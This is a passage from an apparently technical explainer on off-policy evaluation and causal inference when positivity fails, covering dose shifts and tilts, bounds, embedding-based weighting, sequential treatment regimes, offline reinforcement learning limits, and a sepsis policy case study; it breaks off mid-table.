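A wider window includes more patients, but some of them received less effective doses. The best width shrinks as records accumulate. If the analyst assumes only that the curve's slope is limited, the best width h is proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. The best width also depends on how many patients received doses near the one being judged. At 65 mg, a window of ± 2 mg would contain only about four of the 1,000 patients.

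### Shifting each patient's own dose

Giving everyone the same dose is often unrealistic. *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (Schindl, Shen and Kennedy, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work in which the "dose" is the length of a surgical operation. If every operation had to last the same time, surgeons would have to prolong some and cut others short, and knowing the result would not be useful.

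A modified treatment policy instead starts from the dose each person would have received anyway and changes it by a rule, such as "2 mg more" or "20% less". Under the rule "s milligrams more", the people who end up at dose A are those who would otherwise have received A − s. The importance weight of a recorded patient is therefore

w = π₀(A − s | x) / π₀(A | x)

This formula needs no kernel or bandwidth because the policy spreads people over a range of doses, as the records do. If doses are normally distributed, the average squared weight is exp(s² / σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of doses among similar patients. The effective sample size is about the number of records divided by this average, or exp(−s² / σ²) times the number of records.

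| Shift | Effective sample size as a share of the records |
|---|---|
| 2 mg | 85% |
| 5 mg | 37% |
| 10 mg | 1.8% |

A normal density is never zero, so positivity holds in every row, but with a shift of 10 mg, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 18. The relevant σ is the standard deviation of doses among similar patients, which can be much smaller than the standard deviation across the whole hospital. If doctors follow a dosing chart so closely that this σ is only 1 mg, even the 2 mg shift reduces the effective sample size to 1.8% of the number of records.

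### Bounds when a shift leaves the recorded range

Suppose a second hospital's doses are spread evenly between 40 and 60 mg. Adding 2 mg to every dose would give the tenth of patients who are above 58 mg doses that nobody has received. One solution is to leave those patients' doses unchanged, but this evaluates a different policy. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) keep the original policy and report bounds on its effect (*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*).

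They first mark out a region of treatments and covariates with adequate data. They estimate the contribution of people whose new doses fall inside it in the usual way. For each person outside it, they choose an anchor, a point inside the region where the average result is known, and apply a slope limit L, as in the earlier bounds. In the second hospital, the anchor is 60 mg, and the tenth of patients whose new doses fall outside the region are 1 mg above it on average. If recovery changes by at most 0.03 per milligram, the range for the policy's value is 2 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.006 wide. Without a slope limit, it would be 0.1 wide.

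The nearest anchor gives the shortest interval from any single anchor. Khan and colleagues combine the limits from all possible anchors, which can give an even shorter interval when there are several treatments or covariates. Koo and colleagues accept the wider interval because it has a simple meaning, slope times distance, and lets them construct confidence intervals.

Those intervals need one more adjustment. If everyone who leaves the region gets the nearest anchor, the anchors all lie on its edge. In the second hospital, this would put a tenth of the patients at exactly 60 mg, a dose with probability zero in the records, so no importance weight can represent them. Koo and colleagues instead place the anchor slightly inside. A person who lands a distance r outside gets an anchor at a depth of

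ε × (1 − exp(−r / ε))

which is always less than ε. With ε at 0.5 mg, someone 0.1 mg outside gets an anchor 0.09 mg inside, and someone 2 mg outside gets one 0.49 mg inside. The anchors now fill a thin layer that contains real patients. A smaller ε gives tighter bounds but fewer patients in the layer, so the method combines intervals for several values of ε, as Susmann and colleagues do for their thresholds.

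Koo and colleagues compared their bounds with a standard estimator in simulations with two treatments, where the policy cut one treatment by 30%. The standard estimator applies its outcome model to every new dose, whether or not the data support that dose. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in as few as 60% of samples when the treatment had a hard lower limit, and increasing the sample size did not reliably help. The bounds contained the true value in at least 95% of samples in every setting, but this coverage depends on a large enough L. It fell to 93% when L was a quarter of the correct value.

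They also studied pesticide exposure and later hypertension among 259 mothers in California. The data cover seven classes of pesticide, and exposures to five of them were strongly correlated. Reducing all seven by the same percentage, up to 20%, kept at least 97% of the new exposures inside the region. Reducing only the neonicotinoids by 5% put a quarter of the new exposures outside it, and reducing them by 20% put nearly half outside, because few mothers had a low exposure to one class and a high exposure to the others. Each class had a reasonable spread of values on its own, so separate plots of the seven exposures would not have revealed the gap.

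For the neonicotinoid policy, the standard estimator's intervals excluded zero at every reduction, which suggested a protective effect. The bounds included zero from a 5% reduction onward, even with a fairly modest L that let the probability of hypertension change by 15 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. This is good evidence that the apparent effect came from extrapolation. The bounds have a weaker guarantee than in the theory because Koo and colleagues built the region from the same records they analyzed. A version closer to the theory gave intervals 4 to 28 times as wide.

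### Tilting the distribution of doses

Kennedy's rule of multiplying everyone's odds of treatment has a counterpart for doses. An exponential tilt multiplies the density of each dose by exp(δa) and rescales the result so that its area is 1:

q(a | x) = exp(δa) π₀(a | x) / E[exp(δA) | x]

A positive δ makes high doses more common. A dose with zero density keeps zero density, just as odds of zero stay at zero, so the estimand needs no positivity assumption. *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026) extends this to mixtures of exposures, with a separate δ for each exposure.

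For normally distributed doses, a tilt has the same effect as a shift, because it moves the center of the bell curve by δσ² without changing its shape. In the first hospital, a δ of 0.08 per milligram is the same as adding 2 mg. Tilts and shifts differ in the second hospital, where doses stop at 60 mg. A tilt that raises the average dose there from 50 to 52 mg makes doses near 60 mg 1.74 times as common and doses near 40 mg about half as common, but gives nobody more than 60 mg. The effective sample size is then 89% of the number of records. With a stronger tilt that raises the average to 59 mg, the effective sample size falls to 10%.

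Schindl and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. With doses rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every estimator has a worst-case error at least proportional to 1/√(n/δ), so a large tilt effectively reduces the sample size from n to n/δ. To reach this rate, they assume a weaker form of positivity, in which the density stays above a floor near the end of the range that the tilt favors. Gaps elsewhere don't worsen the rate. Without the floor, the error can grow much faster with δ.

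A tilt can also recover the result of a single dose. Schindl and colleagues tilt the doses below the target upward and those above it downward, so that almost everyone ends up near it as δ grows. The error is then of the order

1/δ + √(δ/n)

As δ grows, the bias shrinks and the random error grows, so δ acts like one divided by the bandwidth. The best choice, δ proportional to n^(1/3), gives the same rate of learning as a kernel with a slope limit. This choice also brings back the positivity requirement, because the records must include doses near the target for every kind of case.

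They applied both kinds of tilt to campaign advertising in 16,265 American ZIP codes, in states where the 2008 presidential race was not competitive. Some numbers of advertisements never occurred, and campaigns were unlikely to advertise heavily in places that did not matter to them. Tilting the number of advertisements upward with δ at 5 raised the estimated average contribution per person from $2.00 to $2.20, and most of the gain came before δ reached 1. Tilting it downward lowered the estimate by more. These results apply to somewhat more or less advertising in a pattern much like the existing one, not to heavy advertising in a ZIP code that a campaign had always ignored.

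### Building a dose-response curve from slopes

A dose-response curve shows, for each dose, the average result if everyone received that dose. Estimating it normally requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving every dose. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (Zhang, Chen and Giessing, 2024) replaces this requirement with an assumption about slopes.

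Suppose half of a third hospital's patients are mild cases who receive 40 to 50 mg, and the other half are severe cases who receive 50 to 60 mg, with doses spread evenly within each group. Recovery rises from 0.60 at 40 mg to 0.70 at 50 mg among mild patients, and from 0.40 at 50 mg to 0.45 at 60 mg among severe patients. A plot of recovery against dose drops sharply at 50 mg, but only because the patients switch from mild to severe cases there.

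Within each group, the recovery rate rises with the dose, by 0.01 per milligram below 50 mg and by 0.005 per milligram above it. If these slopes apply to both groups, mild patients would recover at a rate of 0.70 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.75 on 60 mg, and severe patients at a rate of 0.40 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.30 on 40 mg. The average recovery rate over all patients would then be 0.45 at 40 mg, 0.55 at 50 mg and 0.60 at 60 mg.

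Zhang and colleagues' general formula does the same calculation without sorting patients into groups. Let θ(u) be the average slope at dose u among the people who received about that dose, and let A be a person's recorded dose. The curve is

m(a) = E[Y] + E[ ∫ θ(u) du ], with the integral running from A to a

For each person, the integral adds up the slopes from their recorded dose to the target. In the third hospital, the average recovery rate is 0.5375 and the average change given by the integral to 60 mg is 0.0625, so the total is again 0.60.

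The formula is correct if the average slope among people who received a dose equals the average slope among everyone. This holds when the covariates raise or lower a person's results by the same amount at every dose. With two treatments, the equivalent assumption is that A beats B by the same margin for severe and mild patients. In the third hospital, nobody with a mild illness received more than 50 mg, so the records cannot show whether higher doses would harm these patients. The dose must also vary within each kind of case, because otherwise there is no slope to measure.

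In simulations where this assumption held, the method's estimates approached the true curve as the sample grew, while ordinary regression adjustment became unstable near the ends of the dose range. Zhang and colleagues then estimated how fine-particle air pollution affects deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2,132 American counties. Neighboring counties have similar air, so location nearly determines exposure. Without adjustment, estimated mortality peaked at about 8 micrograms per cubic meter and then fell. After adjustment for location and eight social and economic factors, it rose with pollution throughout the range, and the increase was statistically clear below 8 micrograms. The analysis has ten covariates, but the method's fast rate of learning holds for at most four. The analysis also assumes that differences between counties don't change the effect of pollution in ways that would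 distort the average slope, which may be hard to defend for places with different populations and health care.

### Weighting by the features of an action

Unlike doses, the titles a film service can recommend have no natural order. If a service with 1,000 titles recommends them at random, each has a propensity of 1/1,000. When we evaluate a policy that always recommends one title, that title's records each get a weight of 1,000, and only about ten records in 10,000 contain it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, found that the mean squared error of importance weighting grew more than 300-fold when they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000 with the sample size fixed.

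Their solution, marginalized importance weighting, compares how often the two policies choose actions with given features. Write e for the features of an action, such as a film's genre, and p(e | x, π) for the probability that policy π picks an action with those features. The weight is

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

For example, suppose the 1,000 titles fall into ten genres and the service shows each genre in a tenth of visits. The target policy always recommends one comedy that the service has never shown. The weight for that title is undefined, and ordinary importance weighting estimates the policy's value at zero. Weighting by genre instead gives comedies a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. If 1,000 of 10,000 visits showed a comedy and 50 of those visitors watched it, the estimate is 50 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.05, the rate at which visitors watched the comedies they were shown.

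This estimate is right on average under two conditions, besides the usual assumption that x contains all the confounders:

- **Support over features.** The logging policy must have some chance of showing every set of features that the target policy might show. In the example, it must sometimes show comedies.
- **No direct effect.** The action may influence the reward only through its features. All comedies must do equally well with a given kind of visitor.

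Under the second condition, the average reward depends on x and e alone, and the policy's value becomes

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₑ p(e | x, π) E[Y | x, e]

The action itself no longer appears in the formula, so it doesn't matter that some actions are missing from the log.

A large sample of records can show that the first condition is false, but records can't confirm the second for a title that nobody has seen. If only 2% of visitors would watch the new comedy, the estimate of 0.05 is far too high, and collecting more records of other comedies won't correct it.

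Saito and Joachims derive the bias for the case where items with the same features differ. Let q(a) be the average reward of item a and w(a) its ordinary importance weight. For a single kind of visitor and a single set of features, the bias is

Σ π₀(a | e) π₀(b | e) × [q(a) − q(b)] × [w(b) − w(a)], summed over all pairs of items a and b

Suppose a service has only two titles, both comedies, and shows each half the time. Visitors watch the first title 2% of the times it is shown and the second 8%. The target policy always shows the second, so the item weights are 0 and 2, and the genre weight is 1. The bias is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.08) × (2 − 0) = −0.03, so the estimate averages 0.05 when the true value is 0.08. The bias would disappear if the two titles did equally well, or if the target policy showed them equally often. It would also disappear if the features distinguished the two titles,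 but the weights would then be as large as the item weights.

More detailed features therefore reduce bias and increase variance. In one set of simulations, each action had 20 yes-or-no features that together determined its reward. Saito and Joachims got the smallest error by ignoring four of them, which deliberately broke the no-direct-effect condition. When they used the true weights instead of estimated ones, ignoring eight gave the smallest error.

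The new method's advantage over ordinary importance weighting grew with the number of actions. With 10,000 records, ordinary importance weighting had 1.4 times the mean squared error of the new method for 10 actions and 12.4 times for 5,000. In another test, up to 900 of 1,000 actions were removed from the log. The new method with true weights was unaffected, because the features still had support. The error of ordinary importance weighting fell as more actions were removed, because the drop in variance outweighed the growing bias.

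These simulations mostly satisfied the no-direct-effect condition by design. Results were less favorable when Saito and Joachims tested the new method on 100,000 records from an online fashion store that had tried two recommendation policies on 240 items. With four given features, the method did about as well as ordinary importance weighting. When a procedure chose which features to use, the method did better than ordinary weighting in about 80% of runs.

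*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes action features from the inner layers of a model trained to predict rewards, and reports better estimates than with ready-made features. Learned features can help with titles that appear occasionally in the data. For a title that never appears, the model can use only a description, such as the cast or the plot summary, and the estimate relies on the assumption that titles with similar descriptions have similar rewards.

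### Correcting for differences within a group

Items in a group can differ without making the group useless. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) proposes an estimator called OffCEM, which splits the expected reward into an effect of the item's cluster and a leftover effect of the item itself. Importance weights handle the clusters, and a regression model handles the leftover effects. With f̂(x, a) as the model's prediction and c as the cluster, the estimate is

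V = (1/n) Σᵢ { w(xᵢ, cᵢ) × [Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) f̂(xᵢ, a) }

This has the form of a doubly robust estimate with cluster weights in place of item weights. In the service with two comedies, suppose the model predicts rates of 0.10 and 0.16 when the true rates are 0.02 and 0.08. Both predictions are 0.08 too high, so the residuals average −0.08. The cluster weight is 1, so the estimate for "always show the second" is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, which is correct. The model alone would give 0.16, and genre weighting alone would give 0.05.

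The model can be wrong about how well a cluster does overall, as long as it is right about the differences between items within the cluster. This is a weaker requirement than predicting every item accurately. But if an item never appears in the log, its difference from the others is still an extrapolation. Suppose the model predicts an average rate of 0.06 for the comedies that the large service has shown and 0.03 for the new one. The shown comedies had a rate of 0.05, so OffCEM lowers the new comedy's 0.03 by 0.01 and estimates 0.02. The whole gap of 0.03 between the new comedy's estimate and the others' rate comes from the model.

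An analyst who doesn't trust the model can use the same information about genres to calculate a range for a policy's value. If every comedy's rate is within 0.03 of the genre average, the policy that always shows the new title has a value between 0.02 and 0.08. For a policy that shows it to a fifth of visitors and otherwise shows well-recorded titles, the range is only 0.012 wide.

### Actions that combine several choices

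Many services show a slate, a set of items chosen together, such as the five rows of a home page. If each row has ten candidates, there are 100,000 possible slates. A service that fills each row at random would show a particular slate about once in 100,000 visits, so a log of 10,000 visits probably doesn't contain it.

Additive slate estimators assume that the average reward of a slate is the sum of separate contributions from its rows. The analyst then needs records of each item in its row, and those are plentiful. If the logging policy fills the rows independently, the weight for a whole slate is

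w = 1 + Σₖ (wₖ − 1)

where wₖ is the importance weight for the item in row k alone. For a target policy that always shows one particular slate, each wₖ is 10 when the recorded item matches and 0 when it doesn't. A record with no matches has a weight of −4, one with a single match has a weight of 6, and one with all five has a weight of 46. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 46, so 10,000 records are worth roughly 217. Under ordinary importance weighting, the average squared weight would be 100,000.

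The negative weights subtract one observed rate from others. For example, suppose a two-row page had a click rate of 0.05 with items A and C, 0.08 with B and C, and 0.07 with A and D, but the service never showed B with D. If the rows contribute separately, replacing A with B adds 0.03 whatever is in the other row, so the rate for B with D is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. This fails when items interact. If B and D are two versions of the same song, a visitor who wants one is unlikely to want the other, and the true rate may be no higher than 0.08. The records can be used to test for interactions only among the pairs they contain, which do not include B with D.

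Replies written by a language model are combinations of words on a much larger scale, and Saito and Joachims mention language models among the uses where the action set is too large for existing estimators. The analyst can get the probability of each logged reply from the model that wrote it, and so may know every weight exactly and still have no usable estimate. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to produce each word of a 200-word reply, the weight of that reply is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Weighting by features such as topic and length would reduce the weights, but the no-direct-effect condition would then require that readers respond to nothing else in the reply, and a single wrong sentence could violate it.

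## Decisions that follow one another over time

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, and each one can depend on how the patient responded to earlier treatment. A gap in the records can appear at a later decision even if every patient had a real choice at the start.

Suppose the clinic treats its mild patients over two visits. At the first visit, doctors toss a coin to choose A or B for each patient. By the second visit, 20% of the patients on A have kidney trouble, and the doctors switch all of them to B. They toss a coin again for everyone else.

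| First treatment | Kidney trouble | Patients | A at second visit | B at second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| A | Yes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | No | 500 | 250 | 250 |

To evaluate "always A", the analyst needs to know how patients with kidney trouble would fare if they stayed on A, but none of them did. The earlier treatment created this gap, because nobody on B developed kidney trouble. Checking support only at the first visit would miss the gap, and so would checking only the overall count at the second visit, when 450 of the 1,000 patients received A.

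Sequential positivity rules out such gaps. Let hₜ be a patient's history before decision t, including earlier treatments. The condition requires π₀(a | hₜ) to be above zero whenever π(a | hₜ) is, for every decision t and every history that the target policy could produce. As Wen and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover histories that could not arise under that policy. Unconfoundedness must also hold at each decision among patients with the same history.

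The rule "A, but switch to B if kidney trouble develops" meets this condition. If 90% of patients who take A twice recover and 50% of those who switch because of kidney trouble recover, the value of the rule is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The value of "always A" could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92.

Excluding the patients with kidney trouble would not solve the problem. Suppose that among patients who take B twice, 90% of those who could have tolerated A recover and 60% of those who could not, for an overall rate of 84%. After the exclusion, A's recovery rate is 90% and B's is still 84%, because nobody knows which patients on B would have had kidney trouble on A. A then looks better even if the two treatments work equally well for everyone who tolerates A. McClean and Díaz (2025) warn of this bias in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, where they discuss selecting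 patients by characteristics that treatment may have changed.

### Treatment rules that respond to the patient

Medical researchers call a rule for a series of decisions a treatment regime. A static regime, such as "always A", fixes the treatments in advance, while a dynamic regime depends on the patient's condition. Dynamic regimes often have better support in the data because doctors also adjust treatment to the patient's condition. *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* (2018) describes a diabetes study that could have compared starting intensified treatment after one year with starting after two. The investigators expected few patients to remain on the old treatment once their A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, rose above 8.5%, so they studied rules that depend on A1c instead.

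Sometimes doctors can't follow a regime at all. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives the example of adding an NSAID, a common type of painkiller, to opioid treatment. Heart failure rules out NSAIDs, so doctors can't follow this regime for a patient with heart failure who receives opioids.

Jensen, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and responses to positivity violations in longitudinal studies*, examine such gaps in a study of how controlling the oxygen level in arterial blood over time affects the risk of death for intensive-care patients on ventilators. They consider changing the target population, for example by trimming, or changing the intervention by making it more dynamic or more random. Their simulations show that these responses help restore support but also change the estimand.

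They also propose recording whether staff were unable to intervene. Suppose a patient's lungs are so damaged that no ventilator setting brings oxygen into the desired range. Staff cannot follow the regime "keep oxygen in range" for this patient, but they can follow "keep oxygen in range whenever possible". Jensen and colleagues show that inability to intervene will often be a time-dependent confounder, a variable that changes during treatment and affects both later treatment and the outcome. When it is, the analyst has to adjust for it at each decision. Kidney trouble has the same role in the clinic.

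### Checking for gaps at each decision

A dynamic regime can still have gaps if its rule differs from what doctors did. *Is checking for sequential positivity violations getting you down?* (Chatton, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) presents sPoRT, a check that looks for these gaps with decision trees. At each visit, among the people the regime would treat, it searches for groups in which almost nobody was treated. Among those the regime would leave untreated, it searches for groups in which almost everybody was treated. It starts with trees that use one covariate, then allows combinations up to a limit that keeps the groups easy to describe.

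The search was applied to data on 2,352 children with HIV in southern Africa, for four treatment regimes. Two were static, with antiretroviral drugs either started immediately or never started. Under the other two, treatment started once the child's CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, fell below a threshold in number or as a percentage. The search reported a group if it contained at least 5% of the relevant children and the share of the group receiving the prescribed treatment was below a cutoff. The cutoff ranged from about 1% to 10%, depending on sample size.

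| Regime | Groups found up to 3 months | At 6 months | At 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start immediately | 0 | not needed | not needed |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start below the higher CD4 threshold | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Start below the lower CD4 threshold | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Here the dynamic regimes were the ones with gaps in the data. Children who started the drugs stayed on them, so "start immediately" involved only one real decision. The threshold regimes required children to start as soon as they became eligible, but doctors seem to have waited when a child had been healthy. At six months, 43 children who had enrolled with high CD4 percentages had fallen below the higher threshold, and only one of them started treatment at that visit.

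These groups are worth checking, but they are weak evidence of true gaps. For example, in one group, none of the 35 children started at nine months. That would happen about 31% of the time even if each child's chance of starting were 3.3%, the cutoff for that visit.

When Chatton and colleagues pooled the visits, the search found no violations. They consider a pooled treatment model reasonable for these data. It works if children in the same condition were about equally likely to start treatment at each visit. Otherwise, the model fills a gap at nine months with children from earlier visits whom doctors treated differently.

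The recommended response to a structural gap at the first visit is to exclude the affected group from the study and repeat the check. If the gap appears later, the recommendation is to change the regime to allow for cases where treatment is impossible.

### How weights multiply

Importance weighting has to account for the whole series of decisions. The probability of a patient's history is a product of the probabilities of each action and of each change in the patient's condition. Given the same history and action, changes in condition have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. This leaves

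w = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

where Π means the product over all decisions. For the rule that switches patients with kidney trouble to B, a patient who took A twice has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4. One who switched because of kidney trouble has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 1) = 2. The weights add up to 200 × 4 + 100 × 2 = 1,000, so their mean is 1. For "always A" the mean is only 0.8, which reveals the gap.

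Even without a gap in overlap, the records can be almost useless for judging a long sequence of actions, because the probabilities multiply across steps. Suppose a target policy prescribes one action at each step and the logging policy chooses that action half the time. A record then follows the target policy for ten steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a log of 10,000 records would contain about ten such cases.

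Less drastic changes run into the same problem over longer periods. If the average squared weight at each step is c, regardless of what happened before, the average squared weight after T steps is cᵀ. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) states this result for independent steps with the same distribution of weights. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by cᵀ. The table assumes that the logging policy chooses A half the time.

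| Target policy's probability of A | Average squared weight per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.72 | 1.194 | 5.9 | about 7,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ |

With 10,000 records of 50 steps each, a policy that chooses A 60% of the time has an effective sample size of about 1,400, while one that chooses A 72% of the time has an effective sample size of about one. Kennedy's rule produces the first policy by multiplying the odds of A by 1.5. The rule satisfies sequential positivity whatever the doctors did, but with a larger multiplier the weights can still grow very quickly.

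Per-step weighting, also called per-decision weighting, reduces the problem when some rewards come before the end. An action at step 8 can't affect a reward at step 3, so the weight for that reward needs only the first three ratios. If the two policies agree half the time at each step, one record in eight is useful for the reward at step 3. But when the only reward is survival at the end, the weight needs every ratio, and per-step weighting offers no advantage.

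### Marginal structural models

Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 different treatment histories, so most studies can't estimate a separate result for each one. A marginal structural model describes how the average potential outcome depends on the treatment history, for example

E[Y(a₁, …, a_T)] = β₀ + β₁ × (number of visits with treatment A)

The analyst weights each patient by the inverse probability of the treatments received and fits the model to the weighted records.

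Ordinary regression works poorly here because kidney trouble is both a result of the first treatment and a reason for the second. Leaving it out of the regression causes confounding, but including it removes the part of A's effect that comes from damaging the kidneys. Weighting avoids both problems because it adjusts for the reasons behind each treatment choice without comparing only patients with the same kidney function.

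Weighting still needs sequential positivity. With normalized weights, the estimate for "always A" is 0.9, the recovery rate of patients without kidney trouble. A model like the one above can also give an estimate for ten visits on A when nobody had more than six, but that estimate relies on the assumption that each additional visit has the same effect.

### Comparing two regimes that both have gaps

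Researchers sometimes need to compare two static regimes, such as "always A" and "always B", even though some patients could follow only one of them. One approach moves patients toward each regime only where the records support it. McClean and Díaz object that the resulting difference in outcomes may not isolate the effect of the regimes. Each intervention also changes patients' later condition, which affects the treatments they then receive. The difference could be nonzero even if both static regimes would give every patient the same outcome.

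McClean and Díaz propose weighting each patient's difference in outcome by how feasible both regimes would have been throughout. At each decision, the weight depends on two propensities: the chance of continuing "always A" in the condition the patient would have reached under A, and the chance of continuing "always B" in the condition the patient would have reached under B. In the trimming version, a patient counts only if both chances exceed a threshold at every decision. They argue that this effect can be identified from records without positivity, if a stronger form of unconfoundedness than usual holds.

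The effect doesn't correspond to anything a hospital could do, because nobody can observe one patient's condition under both regimes. No experiment could check it either. McClean and Díaz therefore present it as a way to study how two regimes differ, and don't claim it is generally better than the effects of policies a hospital could carry out.

The estimate can also be zero when the real effect is large. Suppose every patient on A has a normal blood marker by the second visit and no patient on B does. If doctors assign treatment by coin toss at both visits, positivity holds, but the two regimes have no second-visit histories in common, so the formula returns zero whatever effect the treatments have. An analyst should check how much the patients' later conditions overlap before interpreting a small estimate as a small effect.

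### Weighting states instead of histories

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with series of decisions, often replaces the full history with a state. A state is a summary detailed enough that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from existing records.

State-visitation weighting uses this structure to avoid the product. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of steps that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The weight of a recorded step is

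w(s, a) = d(s, a) under the target policy / d(s, a) under the logging policy

For example, suppose patients are stable or unstable at each step. Whatever their current state, 80% are stable at the next step after treatment A and 40% after treatment B. If doctors toss a coin to choose the treatment each time, patients are stable in 60% of recorded steps. Under "always A", they would be stable in 80% of steps. A step with a stable patient on A therefore has a weight of 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 2.67, and one with an unstable patient on A has a weight of 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 1. The average squared weight is 2.33 however long treatment lasts, compared with 1,024 when weighting whole histories of ten steps.

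The analyst doesn't need records of anyone who took A throughout. They learn what happens after A from separate steps, then calculate how often patients would be stable if every step used A.

| Method | What must have a positive probability in the data |
|---|---|
| Whole-history weighting | Every full history that the target policy could produce |
| Per-step weighting | Every history up to each reward |
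| State-visitation weighting | Every pair of state and action that the target policy visits |

The saving depends on the state containing everything relevant. If A gradually damages the kidneys and the state does not include kidney function, the method will combine early and late steps and may give the wrong value for "always A".

### When good coverage is not enough

When there are many possible states, an analyst can't estimate each one separately and has to generalize from similar ones. Theoretical work on how much data this takes shows that good coverage alone may not be enough.

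Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe each state-action pair by d numerical features. They assume that the expected future reward under every policy is a weighted sum of these features, and that the data cover all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression works well for a single decision. But for H decisions in a row, they prove that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate a policy's value with reasonable accuracy. With 20 features and ten decisions, (d/2)ᴴ is ten billion.

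Sequences of decisions are difficult to evaluate because errors grow at each step. A standard method estimates the value of the last decision, uses that estimate to value the decision before it, and works back to the start. If each step triples the error, ten steps multiply it by about 59,000. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a similar lower bound for problems with no fixed end.

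Covering all the features is weaker than covering all the states that a policy might visit, which raises the question of whether stronger coverage would solve the problem. The usual stronger condition, concentrability, requires a constant C such that no policy, at any step, makes a state-action pair more than C times as common as it is in the data. In the example with stable and unstable patients, C is 3 if patients start in the same mix as in the records.

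Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this may still not be enough. In their construction, C is at most 16 and the learner has only two possible value functions to consider, one of which is correct for every policy. Yet with S states, any method needs a number of records at least proportional to the cube root of S to find a good policy. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading patterns that the learner can't tell apart from the real ones. Unlike the usual positivity problem, this one comes from extra data that the question doesn't need.

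Foster and colleagues also prove a version for data collected by running actual policies. The required number of records then grows with the smallest of three terms: one that increases with the number of states, one that is exponential in C, and one that is exponential in the length of the problem. The term for C is 2 raised to the power C/32, which is only 4 when C is 64 but about a million when C is 640.

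These results describe worst cases, so they don't show that a particular dataset is inadequate. If there are only a few states and the data cover them well, an analyst can directly estimate what happens after each action. Theorists have also proved that concentrability is enough when the set of value functions the learner considers meets a stronger condition called completeness. Completeness requires that working back one step from any function in the set gives another function in the set. Adding a single function can break this condition, so a more flexible model doesn't necessarily satisfy it.

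### How few patients matched a learned sepsis policy

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, became an early test of these methods. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, with survival as the outcome. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for drugs that raise blood pressure, which gives 25 possible treatments.

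Researchers trained a policy on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855. The policy prescribed one treatment in each state, so only patients whose doctors had chosen that treatment at every step had a weight above zero.

| Policy | Matching patients, of 3,855 | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common treatment in each state | 167 | 6 |

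These figures are averages over repeated splits of the data. The average stay for all patients was 13 steps. Even the policy in the second row, which was built from the doctors' own habits, matched only 4% of patients, so the problem is not limited to unusual policies. Short stays are much easier to match. If doctors agree with a policy 60% of the time, they follow it throughout a 4-step stay in 13% of cases and throughout a 13-step stay in 0.13%. Importance weights would correct for this in a large enough sample, but here there were hardly any matched long stays to give more weight to.

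The estimates were therefore poor. On a scale from −100 to 100, some methods without normalized weights were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A normalized method made "never treat" look better than the doctors' policy, because the patients who received neither treatment were less ill to begin with. An estimate from a model of the patients' progress was less variable, but it put the learned policy's value at about 70, compared with about 30 for the doctors' policy. Reaching 70 would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

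State-visitation weighting would not need matching stays but would depend heavily on how the analyst defines the states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which doctors rarely tried. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) repeated this warning. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do and allow more than one treatment in each state. A doctor could then choose among the options, and many more patients in the records would have a weight above zero.

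## Learning a policy from logs that lack some actions

Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the records and then tried to estimate its value. Learning a policy is harder than judging one fixed in advance, because a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate has a large error.

Suppose an action with plenty of records is worth 0.6, and ten actions with no records are each worth 0.5. An outcome model estimates the ten by extrapolation. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 0.81, so the learner nearly always prefers an untried action to the one worth 0.6.

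| Actions without records | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that the learner picks one of them |
|---|---|---|
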